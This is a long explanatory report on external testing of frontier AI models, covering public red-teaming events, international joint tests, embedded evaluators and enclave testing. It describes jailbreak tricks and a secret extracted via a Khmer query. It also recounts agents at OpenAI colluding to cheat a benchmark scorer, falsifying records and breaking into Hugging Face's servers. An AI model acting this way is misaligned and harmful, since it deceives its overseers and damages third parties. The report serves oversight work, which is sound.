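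The argument for using an outside contractor is that developers need specialists they do not employ. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone, and an independent assessment. Building a realistic company network requires people who know how real attacks unfold, and a developer may need them for only a few weeks before each release. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI's ability to carry out attacks, told The Indian Express that companies like Irregular are necessary, though he wants better safeguards for testers.

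This is a good reason to hire Irregular, but not to let the developer set the deadline and decide what is disclosed. A contract could fix the fee in advance regardless of the result, guarantee time for boundary checks, and require the contractor to report any escape to a public body within a few days. Developers would still get the specialists, and the report could leave out details of their models. Irregular would have difficulty demanding these terms from one client at a time, so they would probably have to come from a regulator or an agreement among the developers.

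### Scale AI's offer to test once and share the result

In 2025, another private company, Scale AI, announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to develop new tests. Developers of any size would be able to have Scale test a model once, then choose whether to share the results with a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries.

Under this arrangement, the government would help write the test and a contractor would run it, whereas Irregular designs its own scenarios. Governments would avoid the cost of building their own testing facilities, and a small developer would avoid repeating similar tests for each country. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. Such tests need much less containment than a cyber range, because the model mostly answers questions and has no network to attack.

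A weakness of the plan is that developers can choose to keep bad scores private, so the institutes may receive mainly good ones. Developers could instead decide before the test whether to share the result. Relying on a single test also brings back the problem of shared faults, because an error in Scale's scoring would affect every institute that accepted the result.

DualChem, the October 2026 chemistry test, was the partnership's first benchmark. It shows that the government and a contractor can build a test together, but it doesn't show whether developers are willing to bring unreleased models to Scale and let several governments see the results.

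## Temporary and travelling exercises: DEF CON 2023 and its successors

Scale AI had earlier built a shared testing system for a two-and-a-half-day event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants took turns at laptops that the organisers supplied and tried to make leading companies' models misbehave. Anyone at the conference could take part, in timed sessions. The organisers were AI Village, which runs the conference's AI area, and two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Mislove (2023) calls the event the first public assessment of its kind in a White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*.

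An event like this needs no permanent building, and unlike a mobile team that visits a single developer, it can test several companies' models at once.

### Eight models behind one interface

The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability, according to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*. Testers reached all of them through Scale's platform and chose tasks from a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting one to show bias against a group, KQED reported.

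2,244 people held 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges, or about eight per person. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that the participants included 220 community college students and others from groups that rarely get an early say in new technology.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) presents the organisers' main findings. The most successful attacks were hard to tell from ordinary use. Testers asked a model to play a role or write a story, or spoke as if they were experts, and the model agreed with them even when they were wrong. An innocent user who talks the same way may get the answer they hoped for instead of a true one. With hostile users, the models mostly matched the user's tone, and in a few cases calmed things down. They did not push these users towards more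 extreme views, as social media systems can.

These findings depend on many kinds of tester, because a small team of specialists would know less about how ordinary people talk to a chatbot.

The organisers couldn't fairly compare the eight models, even though all of them were tested through one interface and on one set of tasks. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a complete service with extra safety layers. A high number of failures might only have reflected which kind of system a company had supplied. The dataset also left out the companies' names. Employees of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the event, were among the report's authors, who say that they worked independently.

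The format suited short attacks on chatbots. Testers had only a chat window, which is less access than AL1, and could not examine a model's internals. Conversations averaged 9.4 messages, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, whereas AISI gives a model up to 100 million tokens for one attack on its range. Companies have little reason to show an unreleased flagship model to 2,244 strangers. A public hall is also the wrong place to test whether a model can explain how to make anthrax, because people nearby could read a correct answer.

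### From one hall to online qualifiers

Later organisers mostly kept the open entry but changed the place, the length and the task.

| Exercise | Where and when | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2024 | Las Vegas, two days in August | 495 | One open model |
| NIST pilot | Online, September–October 2024 | 457 | Three language models |
| CAMLIS 2024 | At a security conference, 24–26 October | Drawn from the 30 best scorers in the NIST pilot | Products from four companies |
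| Singapore 2024 | In person and online, late 2024 | People from nine Asian countries | Cultural bias in language models |
| Gray Swan and AISI | Online, 8 March–6 April 2025 | Open to the public | 22 anonymous models acting as agents |
| Singapore 2026 | 2026 | More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries | Data leaks from simulated apps |

At DEF CON 2024 the organisers wanted evidence of faults rather than points. The 495 participants tested OLMo, a model with public weights, and looked for behaviour that contradicted its documentation. The organisers had deliberately filled that documentation with claims no model could meet. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), participants prepared 200 reports and received $7,400 in bounties. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for the best single submission, explains that the aim was to go beyond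 one-off tricks and find major flaws. A documented flaw is more useful to a developer than a single embarrassing reply, but the exercise produced fewer than one report for every two participants.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the next three exercises in the table, which Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies. Any adult living in the United States could enter the NIST pilot. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, nonsensical trips from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. These subjects are safe enough for public testing, and the same tricks might work on more dangerous ones.

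The pilot also served as a qualifier for the in-person stage at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. There, two teams attacked office software that used generative AI, including a tool that makes videos from text. They looked for six kinds of risk from a NIST list, then judged whether the list was a useful guide for red-teaming. This two-stage design gives organisers a wide range of people first and skilled ones afterwards. However, the finalists no longer represent the public, because the organisers chose them for their skill at breaking models.

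In the Singapore exercise, people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in English and in regional languages. The Singaporean government has used the data to build new tests.

Kennedy and colleagues propose these exercises as a public model that most countries could copy. A public body would recruit testers from the whole population, and developers would bring their systems. They argue that in-house teams are too uniform and too attached to their company's definition of harm, and that general lists of risks fit local circumstances badly. They call the CAMLIS results "scientifically significant", but report no success rates for any of the three exercises. Their paper is therefore better evidence that such exercises are practical than that they find faults a company's own team would miss.

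Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, worked with AISI on a much larger exercise, held online over a month (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful action, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Prizes totalled $171,800. Participants could persist for far longer than in a timed session, but the organisers had less control over who took part and what help they used.

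### The same test in three countries

Government institutes have instead run the same test in several countries and compared the results. They work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

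In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B. Meta had published the model's weights, so the institutes didn't need special access from the company. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores on two public tests, one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension.

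| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from differences in how long the model's answer could be and how the software picked out the final number. The teams found this only by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. On the initial results, a regulator with a pass mark of 95% would have passed the model in the United States and failed it in Singapore.

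The American team scored higher in reading comprehension because it had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions. Its result better reflects what the model can do with expert help, while the lower scores are closer to what a casual user would get.

The second exercise covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways around a model's safeguards. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on all the prompts, and speakers of each language checked the answers.

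Safeguards were usually weaker outside English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. In several languages, including Malay and Cantonese, a model would give a warning and then supply part of the harmful instructions. A tester who didn't read the language could easily have counted the warning as a refusal.

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents could call simulated tools, such as one for sending money. To pass, an agent had to refuse a criminal request, ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or complete an innocent task safely. Of the two models tested, the better one passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed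 14% to 35%.

Those ranges partly reflect the test itself. If translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool failed and the agent had no chance to behave safely or unsafely. The sample was also small. With 156 independent tasks and pass rates near 46%, two languages would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the other part, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that only these three ran the tests, though other members helped analyse them. The three teams first tested two open models with identical settings at every site, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test affected the results most. Taking away a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference,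 but one model did worse when the teams made its choice of words more random.

Results also varied between repeated attempts. On one set of 79 hacking tasks, one model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39. Two sites that ran each task once might report different lists of solved tasks, even with the same model and settings. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts.

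### What has to stay fixed

The network's guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), separates how a model produces its answers from how testers judge them. Testers must always judge answers by the same criteria, with the same scoring guide and graders. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, testers may adapt the prompts to each model, but they should record every change.

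This rule would have explained the reading scores in the first exercise before anyone compared them. It does not yet cover the public exercises, because the guidance leaves out red-teaming and most problems specific to agents. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

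Tasks used in several places need some local adaptation to stay equivalent, because a literal translation can leave an English name in a Telugu sentence or refer to a television star unknown in Nairobi. But every adaptation also changes the test slightly. One answer is to compare places on a core of tasks that need little adaptation, and to report the locally written tasks separately.

Points are a poor basis for comparing results between cities. In Singapore's 2026 challenge, a task's value depended on how many people solved it, so the same attack could earn a different score with a different crowd. That scoring works well for a contest, but for a comparison, organisers would need to record which tasks people solved, how many attempts they made and how long they took.

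Testers are the hardest thing to keep constant across sites. Singapore's institute wrote annotation guides for all its partners, yet Seah and colleagues found that some annotators forced a pass or a fail on unclear cases while others marked them as impossible to judge. AI graders didn't solve the problem, because they disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Before an exercise starts, annotators at every site could grade the same few dozen transcripts and discuss their differences until they mostly agree. For red-teaming, each site would also need testers with similar practice, because experienced hackers will make any model look less safe than beginners will.

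### What a small or distant developer gains

Most small companies that build a product on somebody else's model have no red team. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises can give them temporary access to one. At CAMLIS, companies applied to have their products tested, and the organisers assessed each application against set criteria, so a small developer could be turned down.

A travelling exercise is especially useful where the testers know something that the large institutes don't. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), from IMDA, the Singaporean government's media and technology authority, describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to make an app reveal a secret in English. In Khmer, the participant asked whether it knew any special words, and the app revealed the secret immediately. This is one person and one app, but a company in Phnom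 Penh would want to know about the weakness, and a team in London would probably not have tested for it.

After the visit ends, the developer still has to check its fixes. It can use Moonshot, a free testing toolkit, to rerun the prompts from the second joint exercise, much as other evaluators use AISI's Inspect. Those prompts are public, so later models may have been trained on them.

NIST's new evaluation platform tests models on hidden questions and requires no travel. Organisations and individuals can submit models, and others can contribute data in their own field, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. But it is starting with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which would not help the maker of a Khmer chatbot. A yearly regional exercise and a fixed set of tests to run in between would be more useful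 to that company than either alone.

### Is the public helping itself or the companies?

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues at Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. The paper asks whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Participants usually see a system only after a company has built it, so they can report its failures but have no say in whether it should exist or what it should do. The researchers value the events as public education, but want people's everyday experience of harm to influence development much earlier.

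DEF CON 2023 gives the criticism some support. More than 2,000 people produced 164,208 messages, and the winners received a graphics processor. The organisers suggested that companies could use the data to measure how often their models refuse requests or give toxic answers.

The organisers answer that the alternative is worse, because companies already red-team their models in private, where they decide what counts as harm and who may look for it. A public event lets other people see the failures, and the organisers made the data available to outside researchers as well as to companies. Kennedy and colleagues, several of them from Humane Intelligence, add that a public partner helps civil society keep its "agenda-setting power" over AI.

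That answer is convincing on who gets to test, but weaker on who decides what happens afterwards. In the NIST pilot, a public body, rather than the companies, chose the scenarios, but participants still tested finished systems. The bounties at DEF CON 2024 did pay some people for their work. As a condition of entry, organisers could also require each company to let them publish its results under its own name and to reply to every confirmed fault by a set date. Some companies would stay away, but the public would learn what the others had done with its help, which cannot be learned from the unlabelled 2023 data.

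## Evaluators who work inside developers' offices: METR and the pledges of 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its staff, systems and internal records. The evaluator can study how a model behaves during training, how the company uses it before release, and whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Tlaie and others, argues that developers can also protect their secrets better this way than by opening the same systems to people outside the company.

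METR, the non-profit that is due to review AISI's July incident, has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also assessed four developers in a pilot, mostly from outside.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. METR would judge each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems, then combine the results in a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot that ran from February to May 2026.

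METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents were able to do this, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. The pilot worked like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to non-public information such as how its staff used AI agents.
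2. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.
3. It collected cases of agents misbehaving, including some that the companies reported privately, and examined what the companies' training methods rewarded.
4. It wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.
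5. On 19 May it published the combined findings, which METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, says fill more than 300 pages.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything extreme to gain long-term power.

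Some of the evidence came from the companies' own statements. For example, they told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models to produce reasoning that looks readable. An outsider can't check this without seeing the training.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to some of its internal systems.

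### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

METR warned in May that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag". The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

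OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but all of them installed software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages there, and others replied. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't use this method because they expected the automatic scorer to check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. The agents instead tried to fool the scorer, and some looked for information about it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

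On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it discovered that uploading a malicious dataset made the company's server reveal unrelated data. By the afternoon another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, many after reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

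### Six days at OpenAI

This sequence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit, and was under contract to METR. The three agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and started work in its offices that evening. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August.

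The investigators read agents' messages and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. Agents had also learned to falsify parts of their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

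The return visits changed the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. They had thought it was a stage in a project, and a report based on the first visit alone would probably have contained that mistake.

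The three investigators could not read all this in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of free computing. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying on one of the models they were investigating. They saw no sign that it had lied but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

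About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model. The investigators could not question that model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack. They also had to ask OpenAI for each set of data instead of searching its systems themselves.

The agreed scope left out several important questions:

- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether similar incidents had happened before
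- how far agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an inquiry needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI let the visitors interview staff and read nearly complete transcripts, but did not give them the main model or the training data.

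OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not explained in the text. They said it had not.

### Anthropic's pledge and its first evaluator

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and study models during training to see whether they did what their developers intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

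By early October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

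Accenture is an odd choice for an independent check. Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer if they have other significant business with it. A harsh report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. The non-profits would have less to lose, but they would need donors willing to pay for work that mainly benefits a rich company's customers and the public.

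Anthropic's terms for publication are stronger. Its evaluators may publish without editorial control, and the company may not redact a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*. The same article describes the evaluators' access to offices and tools as limited, which seems inconsistent with "employee-level" access.

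### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer to name its assessors. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor makes it public (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September.

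The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and the longer extracts from the terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
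| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; OpenAI's monitoring, under a preliminary agreement | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run; narrower scope than it had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

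Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. METR will be able to run versions of the model from different points in that training and read records of what it did. This access improves on August, when the investigators could not run the main model at all.

Apollo has published the most detail about its powers. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

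The limits on conversation are more serious. OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches an Apollo assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

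OpenAI dismissed three people in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals give an employee with a worry good reason to stay quiet if they must go through the company before talking to an assessor.

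Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is harsher. Their central criticism is fair on the published terms, since an ordinary employee can ask a colleague an awkward question without telling the company first.

Money could also affect the assessors' independence. Goodfire is closer to a supplier than METR is, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of its work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but a firm that might sell itself to the company it assesses has an unusually large conflict of interest.

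### How much confidence an inside view deserves

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that is useful for comparing these arrangements. At AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At each higher level they see more non-public information, examine more of the company and rely less on its word. At AAL-4 they check continuously. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

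The August visit looks like AAL-1, because it covered one incident and OpenAI supplied the data. METR's pilot was closer to AAL-2, because METR examined whole companies and used much more private information. Putting an evaluator in the building doesn't by itself raise the level, since Transluce's staff could work beside OpenAI's engineers for a year and still see only what the company had approved.

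GovAI's paper recommends that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Under its proposal, the assessments would cover the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models behave as intended. OpenAI's programme touches on most of this, but Apollo's part ends after four months.

### Twelve evaluators, travelling or resident

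Continuous coverage sounds expensive, but it may need no more people than regular visits do. Suppose a mobile team of five visits each of six developers four times a year, for four weeks at a time, and each evaluator works 40 weeks a year:

6 developers × 4 visits × 4 weeks × 5 people ÷ 40 working weeks = 12 evaluators

Twelve evaluators could instead live near the developers, with two working permanently at each. Either way, each developer would get 80 person-weeks of evaluators' time a year. For comparison, the August inquiry used 18 person-days, and Apollo's six people will spend roughly 100 person-weeks at OpenAI in four months.

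The travelling version has less slack than the formula implies. If all 12 evaluators took their holidays in the same weeks, they could field only two full teams at a time and would complete 20 of the 24 visits. To complete all 24, they would have to stagger their leave and keep changing who is on each team. The formula also leaves no time for writing, and one extra week per visit to finish the report would raise the number of evaluators needed from 12 to 15.

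A travelling team can include a hacker, a biologist and someone who studies models' internals, and it can compare what it sees at one company with what it saw at the last. But it would be absent from each developer for 36 weeks of the year. The Hugging Face attack went from a first message to a break-in within three days, and a team would have had about a 31% chance of being at OpenAI in any given week. A company that knows the dates of a visit can postpone risky work until the team has left.

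If two resident evaluators took leave at different times, at least one would be there when something went wrong. They would also learn which records exist and whom to ask, which took the August investigators three visits to find out. But two people can't be expert in everything, and with no other company for comparison, they might not realise that a practice everyone around them treats as normal is unusually careless.

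Finding the 12 evaluators in the example may be harder than paying them. METR reported in June, before Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges, that strong interest from candidates had helped it hire excellent researchers, including some from leading PhD programmes, and an experienced chief operating officer. But OpenAI's agreement with Apollo alone now takes up six evaluators, and every developer that joins will be looking for the same few specialists.

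### What nuclear plants can teach about residents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It normally posts at least two to each site. They walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, read records and talk to workers. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for inspections that need particular expertise.

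Resident inspectors have powers that no embedded AI evaluator has. The plant's owner must give them free office space and, once they pass identification and safety checks, the same immediate access as a regular employee. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Federal rules also forbid the owner to punish workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC. The NRC can fine the owner or order a shutdown, though a resident can't close a plant alone.

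People worry that inspectors who spend years in one place will begin to think like their hosts. The NRC limits postings to seven years to guard against this, and its employees may not own shares in the companies they regulate. Plant owners pay for much of the inspection work through fees to the NRC, but the NRC hires the inspectors and sets their salaries, so an owner can't replace a strict inspector with a lenient one.

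These rules have not prevented every failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over years, and the resident inspectors stationed there had missed it. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant run about six weeks past the shutdown date NRC staff had first proposed, largely to spare the owner expense. That leniency came from headquarters, not from the inspectors who worked beside the plant's staff every day. One case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that no longer stationing inspectors at plants would not be enough to keep a regulator independent.

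The August inquiry also supports this. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They had spent only six days at OpenAI, so the pressure came from needing another invitation, which NRC resident inspectors don't need, rather than from years of friendship.

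Evaluators at AI developers should still rotate, but more often than every seven years, because that is longer than ChatGPT has existed. A term of a year or two would give evaluators time to learn a developer's systems without building a career around that developer. Banning them from taking a job there for some time afterwards would matter at least as much, because a developer can offer an evaluator several times their salary. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

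The NRC's mix of residents and visiting specialists would also suit AI developers. Six of the same 12 evaluators could each live near one developer, while the other six staffed a travelling team of five that visited every developer twice a year. If the visits fell during the resident's leave, each site would be without an evaluator for only about four weeks a year. A single resident would be more exposed to the host's influence than a pair, but the visitors could check the resident's judgement and compare it with what they had seen elsewhere.

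Developers could adopt that timetable voluntarily. A contract can give evaluators the right to speak to any employee unannounced, but the company can decline to renew it after a bad report, so evaluators will probably keep that right only where a law requires outside evaluation.

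## Testing a model that stays on the developer's servers

Most outside evaluators work remotely, sending questions over a network to a model on the developer's machines. This keeps the weights safe but lets the developer see the questions. If the developer sent the weights to the evaluator instead, the questions would stay secret, but the developer would risk losing its most valuable property.

Developers and evaluators both have good reasons for secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and adds that a company may want to keep the weights even from some of its own staff. Evaluators worry that their questions will end up in training data, which can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that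 found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. A developer that knew the questions could also cheat by training a model to hide an ability, or to behave safely on those tasks alone, a danger that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes.

### Three ways to reach the model

The simplest way to test a model that stays on the developer's servers is through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send prompts to the model and receive answers. The developer can promise not to record an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator cannot check whether it keeps that promise. Google DeepMind researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outside prompts confidential.

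Evaluators can also log in to a workspace that the developer runs and use its tools to study the model's internals, but they can't copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting such access with accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an evaluator opens and, for sensitive documents, reading rooms on the developer's premises. Embedded evaluators already use similar workspaces.

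In a secure enclave, the chip encrypts everything in memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The developer puts its model into the enclave and the evaluator puts in its questions, and neither sees the other's material.

| | API | Developer's workspace | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the questions | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator |
| What the evaluator can do | Send prompts and read answers | Also study or change internals with the tools provided | Run code that both sides have approved |
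| Best suited to | Quick tests with questions that needn't stay secret | Open-ended investigation | Fixed sets of secret questions |
| Main weakness | Questions may leak into training | The developer can watch the work | Slow to arrange, and so far tried only on small models |

### An enclave test, step by step

Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither will tell the other how much money they have. They could each type their bank balance into a sealed computer that displays who is richer, erases everything and shuts down. This works if both can check beforehand that the computer will do nothing else.

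In a model test, the sealed computer is an enclave, usually in a commercial data centre, and the two sides use it like this:

1. One side rents the enclave and loads its software, which includes an operating system without a screen, keyboard or remote login.
2. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed report is called an attestation.
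3. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If any differ, it sends nothing.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can first give the other a fake version of its model or questions to practise on.
5. The developer sends its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends its questions and the code that scores the answers. Everything travels over encrypted connections.
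6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

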